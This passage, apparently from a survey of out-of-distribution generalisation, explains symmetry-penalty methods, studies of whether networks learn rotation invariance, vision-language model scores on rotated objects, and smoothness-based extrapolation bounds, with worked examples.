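The method can also be used when the training data include rotated pictures. If their labels are unchanged, the data support the symmetry directly.

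### Why the order of transformations matters

Group invariance requires that $\Gamma(X) = \Gamma(T \circ X)$ for every irrelevant transformation $T$ of the finished input. Mouli and Ribeiro show in Theorem 1 that counterfactual invariance implies group invariance, but a group-invariant representation is not always counterfactually invariant, because an irrelevant transformation may act before a relevant one.

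Their counterexample is a picture of an upright rod, which a quarter turn can lay flat. The label is the rod's orientation, so quarter turns change it and horizontal shifts do not. Let $\Gamma$ add up the pixels in the middle row. For a centred rod one pixel wide and nine long, the sum is 1 when the rod is upright and 9 when it lies flat, so $\Gamma$ separates the labels. Shifting the finished picture sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, only moves pixels along their rows, so $\Gamma$ is invariant to horizontal shifts.

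If we shift the upright rod sideways by five pixels before turning it, the turn converts the horizontal shift into a vertical one. The flat rod then lies five rows from the middle, and the sum is 0 instead of 9. In a similar test on 60-by-60-pixel images, Mouli and Ribeiro trained a network to predict orientation with strict invariance to horizontal shifts. It was 100% accurate on the training images but 75% accurate on images shifted by 20 pixels before the turn.

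The two kinds of invariance coincide if the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup of the group generated by all the transformations (Theorem 2). A subgroup $H$ is normal if $ghg^{-1}$ belongs to $H$ for every $h$ in $H$ and every $g$ in the larger group. Horizontal and vertical shifts together form a normal subgroup, but horizontal shifts alone do not, because turning the picture, shifting it sideways and turning it back amounts to a vertical shift.

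The proof moves all the irrelevant transformations to the end. If $H$ is normal, then an irrelevant transformation followed by a relevant one has the same effect as the same relevant one followed by some irrelevant one. Repeating this exchange puts all the irrelevant transformations after the relevant ones, where group invariance cancels their effect.

The rest of the method assumes normality. Permuting an image's colour channels commutes with rotating it, so normality holds for that pair whichever of the two is irrelevant. It fails if vertical flips are irrelevant and quarter turns matter, since a quarter turn, a vertical flip and a quarter turn back give a horizontal flip. The modeller doesn't know which groups are irrelevant and so may be unable to check normality in advance.

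### Averaging over a group

To find weights that are invariant to a group, Mouli and Ribeiro use an old tool of algebra, the Reynolds operator. This is the average of all the group's transformations, written as matrices:

$$\bar T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{G}} T.$$

Transforming an input before averaging only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so $\bar T$ gives the same result for an input and all its transformed versions. Averaging twice is the same as averaging once, so the eigenvalues of $\bar T$ are all 0 or 1. A unit's weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ is invariant to the group exactly when $w$ is a left eigenvector of $\bar T$ with eigenvalue 1, that is, when $w^\top \bar T = w^\top$.

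For an input of two numbers and the group that contains only the identity and the swap of the two positions,

$$\bar T = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix replaces both numbers with their mean. It leaves the direction $(1, 1)$ unchanged and sends $(1, -1)$ to zero. Any pair of weights is a combination of these two directions, so a unit computes

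$$\alpha(x_1 + x_2) + \beta(x_1 - x_2) + b$$

before its activation function, and it is invariant to the swap exactly when $\beta = 0$.

Suppose the label is the sum of the two numbers and that the second number is always one larger than the first, as in $(1, 2)$ with label 3 and $(5, 6)$ with label 11. Both $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = b = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = b = 5$ fit the data perfectly, because $x_1 - x_2$ is $-1$ in every training pair, so $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b$ cancel. For the unseen input $(2, 1)$, the invariant solution, with $\beta = b = 0$, gives the correct answer, 3, while the other gives 13. A penalty on using $\beta$ favours the invariant solution.

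Data augmentation would also work here. If $(2, 1)$ with label 3 is added to the training set, every solution with $\beta \neq 0$ and the same cancellation gets that example wrong. The methods differ when order matters. If the label is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the gap between the numbers varies, the only perfect fit of this form is $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. Augmentation would still add swapped copies with the wrong labels, whereas a moderate penalty on $\beta$ would let training move $\beta$ away from zero to fit the data.

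If the gap $x_2 - x_1$ is always one in training, though, the data don't contradict the symmetry. The symmetric rule $1.5(x_1 + x_2) - 0.5$ then fits the labels $2x_1 + x_2$ perfectly without using $\beta$. The method therefore retains a symmetry that doesn't exist and predicts 4 for $(2, 1)$, where the correct answer is 5.

### Ordering weights by their symmetries

A list with several groups requires more than two directions. For each subset of the list, Mouli and Ribeiro find the weights that are invariant to exactly the groups in that subset. They start with the weights invariant to every group. They then take those invariant to a smaller subset, subtract the part already found, and continue down to weights with no invariance. They prove in Theorem 3 that the resulting subspaces have exactly the intended symmetries.

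In one example, a filter for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels has 27 weights, and the candidate symmetries are quarter turns and permutations of the colour channels. Invariance to quarter turns requires the four corners to share one weight and the four edge pixels to share another, while the centre has its own. This leaves three free weights per channel, or nine in all. Invariance to colour permutations requires each channel to have the same nine weights. Invariance to both leaves only three free weights.

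| Invariant to | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Turns and colours | 3 |
| Turns only | 6 |
| Colours only | 6 |
| Neither | 12 |
| **Total** | **27** |

The network learns one coefficient for each of these 27 dimensions, plus a bias, so it has as many parameters as before and can still represent any filter. Only the penalty changes what it tends to learn. If $l$ is the smallest number of symmetries in any subspace that the layer uses, the penalty is

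$$R = \#\{\text{subspaces with more than } l \text{ symmetries}\} + \#\{\text{used subspaces with exactly } l \text{ symmetries}\}.$$

For the filter, $R$ is 1 if the layer uses only the subspace with both symmetries, 2 if it also uses one of the subspaces with a single symmetry, 3 if it uses both of those, and 4 if it uses any weights with no symmetry. A count has no useful gradient, so during training the researchers replace each yes-or-no term with a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the weights grow.

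Training minimises the loss plus $\lambda R$, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$. Mouli and Ribeiro train with several values, measure accuracy on held-out data from the training environment, and select the largest $\lambda$ whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. Selecting the most accurate model would not work, because accuracy on held-out upright pictures does not measure how well a model handles rotated ones.

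For images, the special filters replace ordinary convolutional filters, and the network sums each feature over all positions after the last convolutional layer. Rotating the image then moves the features without changing their totals. For sequences, only the first layer that combines positions needs the special weights, because later layers cannot undo an invariance.

### Sixes and nines

In a simplified version of the 6 and 9 case, two pixels describe each digit. The first is 1 if the digit has a closed loop at the top, and the second is 1 if it has one at the bottom. A 1 is then $(0, 0)$, a 6 is $(0, 1)$, a 9 is $(1, 0)$ and an 8 is $(1, 1)$. A half turn swaps the two pixels, so the case reduces to swapping two numbers.

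Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of the four digits. A network with half-turn invariance can use only the number of loops, which is one for both 6 and 9, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A network that also uses the difference between the pixels can reach 100%. This 25-point loss far exceeds the tolerance, so the selection rule rejects a penalty strong enough to enforce the symmetry.

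Without the 9s, the number of loops identifies every remaining digit. The invariant network makes no errors on the training data or on held-out data, so the method keeps the symmetry. If a 9 appears later, the network labels it 6. No method can be expected to produce a label absent from its training data, but the network would make the same error if the task were only to detect 6s. A network sensitive to the position of the loop might avoid the error in that task.

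A few 9s may not be enough to prevent the error. If 9s make up 4% of the pictures and 6s are more common, a network that calls every 9 a 6 loses 4 points of accuracy, which is within the tolerance. The rule can therefore keep a false symmetry if the training data contradict it only rarely.

Rejecting half turns also means rejecting quarter turns, because two quarter turns make a half turn. The exact penalty depends on whether a layer uses any orientation-sensitive weights, not on which digits they help classify. Once the network needs such weights to tell 6s from 9s, the penalty no longer pushes it towards classifying a turned 3 or 4 correctly.

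The orientation of a rod changes under a quarter turn but not under a half turn. If the list of candidate symmetries contains only the full group of quarter turns, the method can only keep or drop the whole group. To let it keep just the half turns, the modeller must list them as a separate group.

### Twelve tests

Mouli and Ribeiro tested the method on eight image tasks and four sequence tasks. The images were coloured handwritten digits, only 3s and 4s in half the image tasks and all ten digits in the others. The transformations included quarter turns, vertical flips and permutations of the colour channels. In each task, they chose which transformations were irrelevant, held those fixed in training and varied them at random in testing. They varied the relevant ones in both, and the network had to predict them along with the digit.

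The sequences consisted of ten integers between 1 and 99, and the list contained all 45 swaps of two positions. There were four kinds of label:

- the sum of all ten numbers, for which every reordering is irrelevant
- the sum of all but the first, for which reorderings of positions 2 to 10 are irrelevant
- the sum of the even positions minus the sum of the odd ones, for which reorderings within each of the two sets are irrelevant
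- the length of the initial run of numbers that are 20 or larger, for which no reordering is irrelevant

The training sequences for the first three labels were always sorted. The standard network in the table is a convolutional network for images and a transformer for sequences. The forced network is invariant to every group on the list. For sequences, the forced column gives the best of three order-invariant designs.

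| Data | Irrelevant transformations | Standard | Forced | Mouli and Ribeiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 4 | none | 96.1% | 16.0% | 94.5% |
| | colours | 15.1% | 50.1% | 94.2% |
| | turns, flips | 54.9% | 32.1% | 95.8% |
| | all three | 49.5% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| All digits | none | 89.4% | 15.6% | 90.9% |
| | colours | 4.5% | 47.6% | 88.7% |
| | turns, flips | 25.9% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| | all three | 11.3% | 68.5% | 65.0% |
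| Sequences | none | 100.0% | 23.4% | 95.7% |
| | within odd and even positions | 0.9% | 1.0% | 71.9% |
| | positions 2 to 10 | 12.2% | 10.7% | 42.1% |
| | all positions | 20.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The standard networks did well only when every transformation mattered, which made the test data resemble the training data. With 3s and 4s and all three transformations irrelevant, the standard network scored 49.5%, no better than guessing between two digits. The forced networks did best when every symmetry on the list was correct. When colour mattered but turns and flips did not, the forced network scored 32.1%, close to the one in three that a colour-invariant network would get by guessing among red, green and blue.

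Mouli and Ribeiro's method had the highest accuracy in seven tasks and tied for the highest in one. In the other four, it was at most 4.3 points behind the best method. So in these tasks, a user who doesn't know which symmetries hold would lose little accuracy by choosing it over either alternative, and could gain a lot.

Accuracy was much lower on all ten digits when turns and flips were irrelevant. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the researchers counted a turned 6 as a 6, although it looks like a 9, and a flipped 2 resembles a 5. If both pairs were impossible to tell apart, no classifier that reported only the digit could exceed about 80% accuracy. The conflict between upright 6s and 9s may also have weakened the pressure towards invariance for the other digits, as in the two-pixel example. The results don't separate these explanations.

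### How much the penalty contributed

Mouli and Ribeiro also report results for each value of $\lambda$, including zero, where the network has the special weights but no penalty. On the task with 3s and 4s, where turns and flips are irrelevant, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 increased test accuracy from 43.6% to 95.8%. Accuracy on held-out training data fell slightly, from 99.8% to 98.4%, so it would have been a poor guide to test accuracy. The improvement came from the rule of preferring the largest acceptable penalty, and is good evidence that the default symmetry itself was responsible.

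The evidence from the sequences is weaker. Without any penalty, the method's feedforward network averaged 80.4% on the sum of all numbers but the first, compared with 12.2% for the transformer. Part of its advantage seems to come from its architecture, whose units add up inputs and so suit labels that are sums. With the penalty chosen by the selection rule, $\lambda = 10$, accuracy fell to 42.1%. Both of the network's averages are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of ±74 and ±19 points, because results differed greatly between the five random seeds, but the rule clearly does not always find the best penalty.

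The sequence tasks also show that training data can "contradict" a symmetry in practice even when a rule with that symmetry fits them. The method drops a symmetry when the data are too hard for the network to fit with the symmetry in place. In the sorted training sequences, a given set of numbers always appeared in the same order, either increasing or decreasing, so an order-invariant network could in principle have learned the correct label for every set. With $\lambda = 100$, however, held-out accuracy on the sum of all but the first number fell to 15.7%.

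For a short list of symmetries, one could get a similar effect with data augmentation by training one network for each combination and keeping the largest combination that doesn't reduce held-out accuracy. Three groups would require eight networks, but the 45 swaps have about 35 trillion subsets, which is too many to try. The penalty handles all 45 swaps in a single training run for each value of $\lambda$, and finding the subspaces took less than a minute in every experiment.

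### Which changes a finite linear group can describe

Mouli and Ribeiro's guarantee covers finite groups of linear transformations that the modeller has listed. These symmetries extend the answer for each training input only to its transformed versions. On the number line, a linear transformation multiplies by a constant, and the only constants that generate a finite group are 1 and $-1$. These symmetries can therefore extend $x^2$ from the training interval $[0, 3]$ to $[-3, 0]$, but not to $x = 6$.

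Rotations by arbitrary angles and changes of scale also form infinite groups. A modeller can approximate the rotations with a finite set of angles, but rotating a pixel grid by 10 degrees requires interpolation, so the rotation is no longer exactly reversible. Changing a camel's background from sand to grass is harder still, because the transformation would have to separate the animal from its background in every picture, and no fixed matrix acting on the pixels does that.

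The penalty also cannot detect some symmetries in the list. To save time, the algorithm stops as soon as the subspaces it has found cover all possible weights. For five numbers and the ten swaps of two positions, it stops with five directions. All weights are equal in one direction, and each of the others singles out one of the positions 1 to 4. The weights $(1, 3, 1, 3, 1)$ are invariant to swapping positions 2 and 4, and $(1, 3, 1, 4, 1)$ are not, but both have a penalty of 3 because they use the same three directions. Mouli and Ribeiro describe a pair of this kind and leave the problem to future work.

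Stopping early also makes the penalty depend on how the positions are numbered. Weights that single out position 1, such as $(2, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, have a penalty of 2. Weights that single out position 5 are invariant to the same number of swaps, but their penalty is 5, because position 5 has no direction of its own and they have to use all four of the other directions.

### Asymmetry learning

A year later, *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2022) replaced the list of finite linear groups with a list of equivalence relations. An equivalence relation sorts inputs into classes whose members are alike in some respect. The associated transformations, which need not be linear, move an input within its class. The input again starts as a hidden object, and the training and test environments apply different random transformations to it.

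To decide which symmetries the classifier must break, Mouli and Ribeiro search over causal models, each of which links the label to some of the listed transformations. They look for the simplest model that accounts for the label changes in the training data. If the label changes with only one transformation, a model that links it to that transformation alone is simpler than one that adds a second. As before, a symmetry holds until there is a reason to break it, but the reason is now a causal link instead of a weight in a neural network.

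They prove that, under certain identifiability conditions, the search finds classifiers that perform equally well in the training and test environments. They also apply the method to two physics tasks. *Causal Machine Learning* illustrates the method with a swinging pendulum, where the prediction should not depend on the initial potential energy. A group of permutations would not describe this invariance, because reordering the recorded positions of one swing does not produce those of a swing that starts from a different height. The survey also notes a limitation, that someone must specify the equivalence relations before the search can begin.

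### Testing the default against other evidence

Symmetry in the inputs and symmetry in the labels are different properties. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues point out that augmentation and symmetric architectures help if transformed inputs are likely to occur in testing. They measure how far a dataset departs from a symmetry by training a classifier to distinguish the original examples from randomly transformed copies. On a set of upright digits, such a classifier should easily recognise most rotated copies.

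The classifier's accuracy shows that the training data lack variation but not why, so it is compatible with two opposite conclusions. Under economical sampling, all the digits are upright because orientation doesn't matter. Or they may be upright because digits in this application always are, in which case orientation is useful information and invariance only discards it.

*A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* likewise starts from a list of possible symmetries and estimates the extent to which each is present in the data. Mouli and Ribeiro address a different question, because a symmetry can be absent from the inputs and still hold for the labels. Other methods don't use a list. For example, the method in *Learning equivariant models by discovering symmetries with learnable augmentations* (2025) learns the transformations during training.

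### Counterfactual examples and matched pairs

People may be able to supply examples of an irrelevant transformation's effect even when they cannot write the transformation down. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the information bottleneck method of Ahuja and colleagues and identify two situations in which both that method and invariant risk minimisation fail to learn the invariant features. Their remedy provably recovers these features, even from a single environment, but it requires counterfactual inference. They also show that the best solution can be attainable even when the invariant features fall outside their training support, contrary to a key assumption of the original method.

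Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, use pairs of examples that should receive the same prediction. Two pictures of the same camel, one on sand and one on grass, would form such a pair. They do this because methods such as invariant risk minimisation typically do worse than ordinary training in practice, and other methods need data from the test environment, which may be unavailable.

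In a linear model, if $x$ and $x'$ must receive the same prediction, then $w \cdot (x - x') = 0$, so each such pair rules out one direction for the weights. In the example with two numbers, the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ differ by $(-1, 1)$, which forces $\beta$ to be zero. A single pair thus imposes the same constraint as the swap group, without requiring a formula for the transformation or a label for either input.

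If the spurious features span 100 dimensions, a linear model needs 100 pairs with independent differences to remove them all. Pairs that all differ in the same respect would remove only one dimension. A single group on Mouli and Ribeiro's list can remove many dimensions at once; the quarter turns, for example, reduce the filter's 27 weights to 9. But pairs can describe changes that are not linear or reversible, such as a new background. In both cases a person has to confirm that the label stays the same. An incorrect pair, such as a 6 matched with a 9, would impose a false invariance, just as a wrong augmentation does.

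## Whether ordinary training discovers a symmetry

Matched pairs and lists of symmetries both have to come from a person. But some datasets already contain examples of the symmetry, though only for some classes. A child, for example, handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few. If a network could learn from the toys that turning an object doesn't change what it is, it could recognise a wardrobe from an unfamiliar angle without further data.

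Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on handwritten digits. They rotated every digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and removed the upright images of one class, such as the 5s, from the training data. They did this for each digit in turn, with a multilayer perceptron (in which each unit connects to every unit of the next layer), a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

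All three networks were about as accurate on new images in the trained poses as on the training data, but much less accurate on the missing pose. Even after more than 1,000 passes through the data, they showed no grokking, the sudden generalisation seen on some algebraic tasks long after networks have fitted the training data. Accuracy on the missing pose improved when the researchers used more angles, and with enough of them the networks succeeded.

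Part of the failure may occur because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. When upright 6s are missing from the training data, upside-down 9s are still there, labeled 9. But this affects only the 6 and the 9.

### Reading the error from a spectrum

Perin and Deny explain the result with the neural tangent kernel, which treats training as regression on fixed similarities between inputs. They take one digit from each of two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and rotate each to $N$ equally spaced angles. These rotations form a cyclic group, because repeating the smallest one $N$ times restores the original image. For a multilayer perceptron and images scaled to the same length, the similarity of two images depends only on their dot product. Rotating both images by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged, so the similarity of two rotated copies of one digit depends only on the angle between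 them.

If the $2N$ images lie on a circle, alternating between the classes, and each is equally similar to its two neighbours, then the matrix of similarities, $K$, is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the circle, so Fourier analysis applies. The slowest wave is constant. The fastest wave, with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$, changes sign at every step and so matches the alternating labels exactly.

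Suppose we leave out image $i$ and predict its label from the others. A standard identity for kernel regression gives the error as $(K^{-1}y)_i / (K^{-1})_{ii}$, where $y$ is the list of labels. Since $y$ is an eigenvector, the numerator is $\pm 1/\lambda_N$. The denominator is the same for every image and equals the average of $1/\lambda$ over all frequencies. The size of the error is therefore

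$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle},$$

and the prediction has the right sign if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

With two poses per class, let $b$ be the similarity between the two poses of one digit and $a$ the similarity between images of different digits. The eigenvalues are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1-2a+b$. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so take $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$. The error is then $2.5/1.375 = 1.82$, and the prediction for an image with label $+1$ is $-0.82$, which has the wrong sign. If we swap the values of $a$ and $b$, the error is 0.82 and the prediction is 0.18, which has the correct sign.

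The formula also shows why more angles help. In Perin and Deny's simplest case, the two classes lie on parallel circles of radius 1, and similarity falls with squared distance. If two points at distance $d$ have similarity $e^{-2d^2}$, the formula gives the following predictions for a missing point whose label is 1:

| Poses per class | Circles 0.33 apart | Circles 0.59 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.62 | −0.31 |
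| 8 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Moving the classes apart increases $\lambda_N$, which reduces the numerator. Adding poses brings neighbouring points closer together, which makes some of the other eigenvalues tiny and the denominator large. The calculation does not represent the rule that turning an object preserves its label. The similarity function stays the same, and the prediction improves only because the known poses are closer to the missing one.

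Real digits don't alternate so neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make the matrix circulant. Even so, the formula closely matched exact kernel predictions for pairs of digits at eight angles. They then extended it to all ten classes, with 13 original images in each, by comparing the left-out class with every other class in turn. In this version, the classes with complete sets of poses serve only as wrong answers and add no information about rotation. The predicted accuracy still rose with the number of angles much as a trained perceptron's did, with no sudden jump. This is good evidence that the perceptron was relying on nearby poses, because the spacing between angles should have mattered much less if it had learned the rule.

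### Networks that already contain the symmetry

The same formula predicts zero error for one kind of convolutional network. Such a network applies the same filters at every position of an image, then averages each filter's responses over all positions. With wrap-around edges, shifting the image does not change these averages, so all shifted copies of an image have similarity 1 to one another. In the two-pose example, $b = 1$, so the eigenvalue $1-b$ is zero, its inverse is infinite, and the error is zero. Perin and Deny confirmed this on shifted digits, where the error was zero to numerical precision. A convolutional network with an ordinary final layer, which gives each position its own weights, did not generalise well on the same task.

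The averaging network also had low errors on rotated digits, although its design does not guarantee invariance to rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that it detects small patterns that rotated copies share. Their formula was less accurate for this case. When they changed the network so its filters no longer overlapped, it misclassified some pairs.

### Ensembles trained on augmented data

Symmetry can also emerge in networks not designed for it, if the training data contain every transformed copy of every example. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that, for infinitely wide networks and a finite group, the average prediction over many random starts respects the symmetry at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Rotating a test image has the same effect on its similarities to the training images as rotating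 all the training images the other way. With full augmentation, rotating the training images only reorders the training set, so the average prediction stays the same.

An ensemble can be nearly symmetric even when its individual networks are not. In one experiment, networks learned the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. In another experiment, networks trained on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations were tested on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the rotated digit the same label as the unrotated one in 15.2 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks and 15.1 for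 a network designed to be symmetric.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width and allows random augmentation. It requires that a network's starting parameters be as likely as their transformed versions, and that the architecture not favour one orientation, as one with lopsided filters would. Each possible network then has an equally likely counterpart that makes the corresponding predictions on transformed inputs, so their asymmetries cancel when predictions are averaged over all possible networks.

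These theorems do not cover the experiment with the missing pose, because rotating that training set would produce images that are not in it. Full augmentation would supply the upright 5s, but it requires knowing the symmetry in advance. The theorems also guarantee only that an ensemble's predictions are consistent across orientations, so it can give the same wrong label in all of them.

A single network can sometimes extend a symmetry learned from augmented data beyond the range of that data. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers on three-dimensional objects represented as sets of points. They applied small rotations, shifts or changes of scale in training, and the learned invariance carried over to larger ones in testing. A transformer compares points through weighted products of their coordinates.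 With suitable weights, these are ordinary dot products, which rotation does not change. The trained networks' comparisons were nearly constant under rotation. This looks more like a learned rule than the digit results do, but the architecture makes that rule easy to express, and the augmentation covered every class.

### When features change during training

Perin and Deny's theory uses a fixed kernel, so it doesn't account for a network adapting its measure of similarity to the data. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks with other starting scales, greater depth or different data might learn the symmetry. They also cite a 2020 finding that the kernel of a finite network changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data.

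Kernels that adapt their features can recover a symmetry in at least one setting. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained such kernels to add two numbers modulo 61, where swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged. After training on a random half of all the sums, the kernels predicted every remaining sum correctly, and their features encoded the task's symmetries.

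When researchers withheld every sum of a number with itself from training, the kernels' accuracy on those sums was 0%. Moving one randomly chosen example from the training set to the test set raised one kernel's test accuracy to 98%. Removing examples in swapped pairs, such as $(3, 8)$ together with $(8, 3)$, did not help. The kernels failed when the training set was perfectly symmetric under the swap, so learning the symmetry depended on which examples were missing as well as how many.

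*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) provides the best evidence from images that invariance can spread between objects. Cooper, Harari and colleagues trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, showing 10 to 40 of them in all orientations and the rest in a narrow range. Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose as more objects were shown in all orientations, although the total number of images stayed the same. This happened even when the fully observed objects were aeroplanes and the others abstract block figures. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) likewise reports that training on more combinations of category and viewpoint improves accuracy on unseen ones.

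Nearness to other poses of the same object cannot explain these gains, because those poses did not change. But most of the improvement was for orientations that amount to turning a familiar view within the picture plane, and many views that required turning the object in depth remained difficult. Perin and Deny's digits also turned within the picture plane, so the two results are in some tension. Cooper and colleagues used up to 40 fully observed objects instead of nine classes, and rendered objects instead of handwriting, but it is unclear which difference matters.

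Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, that invariance transferred poorly from large classes to small ones. They trained networks on Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle, with 4,828 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The networks' predictions were far less stable under rotation for the small classes. The trend persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of rotated copies differed. For changes in background brightness and stroke thickness, the researchers improved invariance on the small classes by training a second network to produce these changes and applying it to examples from those classes.

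### Objects in unusual poses

Augmentation is harder for solid objects than for digits. A program can rotate a photograph of a chair in the picture plane, but it cannot easily show the underside of the seat. Abbas and Deny (2022) note in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that one would instead have to collect a very large number of pictures of objects in unusual poses.

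*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object, with a choice of two names for each image. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 98.9% on the rotated objects with unlimited viewing time, but 69.8% when they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds. Extra viewing time evidently helps people recognise a rotated object, whereas the five networks process every image in the same fixed number of steps.

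The researchers included 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network had misclassified them, which exaggerated the gap between the five networks and people. On the other 51 images, the networks averaged 80.0%, still well below people's nearly perfect score.

Systems that combine vision and language varied widely on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Gemini's result shows that a trained system can match people on this test, but it doesn't show whether Gemini learned a general rule or had trained on more poses.

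Tests from 2026 mostly concern the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve vision-language models detected with an average accuracy of 87.8% that an object had turned, but they estimated the angle poorly. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models could read text both upright and rotated, yet almost never predicted from the upright image how it would read when rotated.

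Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether rotating one image could produce another. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% on pairs of photographs and 92.3% on sketches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7% and 86.5%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, tested with a different set of angles, they scored 75.6% and 76.9% respectively. The researchers conclude that the models rely more on familiar content than on geometry. Gemini's score of 89.3% on printed English letters fits this explanation. GPT-5.2's score of 74.3% on those letters fits less well, because it is slightly below its score on the 50 scripts.

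## How smoothness limits the distance of extrapolation

Symmetries cannot extend $x^2$ from the interval $[-3, 3]$ to $x = 6$. A modeller can instead assume that the target is smooth, so that its behaviour inside the training region limits its possible values a short way outside. How far outside depends on the kind of smoothness assumed.

### Bounds from the distance between distributions

A weak form of smoothness is a limit $L$ on the slope. If neither the target nor the trained model is steeper than $L$ anywhere, the gap between them grows by at most $2L$ per unit of distance. A model that is within 0.01 of the target at the edge of the data is therefore within $0.01 + 2Lu$ of it at a distance $u$ past the edge.

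The usual bound for a whole test distribution has the same form. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, write it as

$$\text{error}_\mu \lesssim \text{error}_\varrho + D(\mu, \varrho),$$

where $\varrho$ is the training distribution, $\mu$ the test distribution, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $D$ is often the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the training inputs fill a unit cube in $d$ dimensions and the test cube has sides longer by $\delta$, this distance is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$. With 100 inputs and sides 25% longer, it is about 2.5, which is no help if the labels lie between 0 and 1. More training data reduce the first term but not the second.

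A slope limit alone cannot give a much better guarantee, because it still allows any ramp that is no steeper than the limit.

### From a single prediction to an interval

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limit from the data. They choose an order $q$ and assume that the target's $q$-th derivative, in every direction, is no more extreme outside the training support than inside it. For $q = 1$ and one input, let the slopes inside the support $\mathcal{D}$ run from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$. For any $x$ to the right of the data,

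$$\sup_{x_0 \in \mathcal{D}} \big[f(x_0) + s_{\min}(x - x_0)\big] \le f(x) \le \inf_{x_0 \in \mathcal{D}} \big[f(x_0) + s_{\max}(x - x_0)\big].$$

Each training input $x_0$ gives a valid pair of limits, and the formula takes the tightest ones. Limits for higher orders follow from Taylor's theorem in the same way.

A sine observed between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ has slopes from $-1$ to 1. If its slopes stay in that range past the edge, its value at a distance $u$ beyond it lies between $-u$ and $u$. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that predicting the midpoint of this interval, here zero, minimises the worst-case squared error. They also divide the interval's width by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is $2u/0.2$, which reaches 1 at only $u = 0.1$.

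For $x^2$ on $[-3, 3]$, the slopes range from $-6$ to 6, so the first-order limits at $x = 6$ are $-9$ and 27. The true value, 36, lies outside these limits because the parabola keeps getting steeper. With $q = 2$, the interval shrinks to exactly 36, since the second derivative is 2 everywhere. The training data could have been used to detect that first order was the wrong choice, because first-order limits computed from $[-2, 2]$ allow at most 8 at $x = 3$, where the observed value is 9.

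A ramp that starts just outside the window is a harder case. If the target is zero throughout the window, all its derivatives there are zero, so the prediction interval outside has zero width. This prediction looks certain, but it is wrong if the target starts to rise just past the edge, with the foot of the ramp rounded so that the derivatives exist. Testing on a held-out part of the window would not reveal the error.

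The intervals are still more informative than a good fit. In one simulation, Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to data from a linear and a nonlinear target. The training errors were almost the same, 0.31 and 0.30, but only the line fitted to the linear target extrapolated well. Intervals built from a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, stayed narrow for the linear target and widened for the nonlinear one.

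### Why analytic continuation is ill-conditioned

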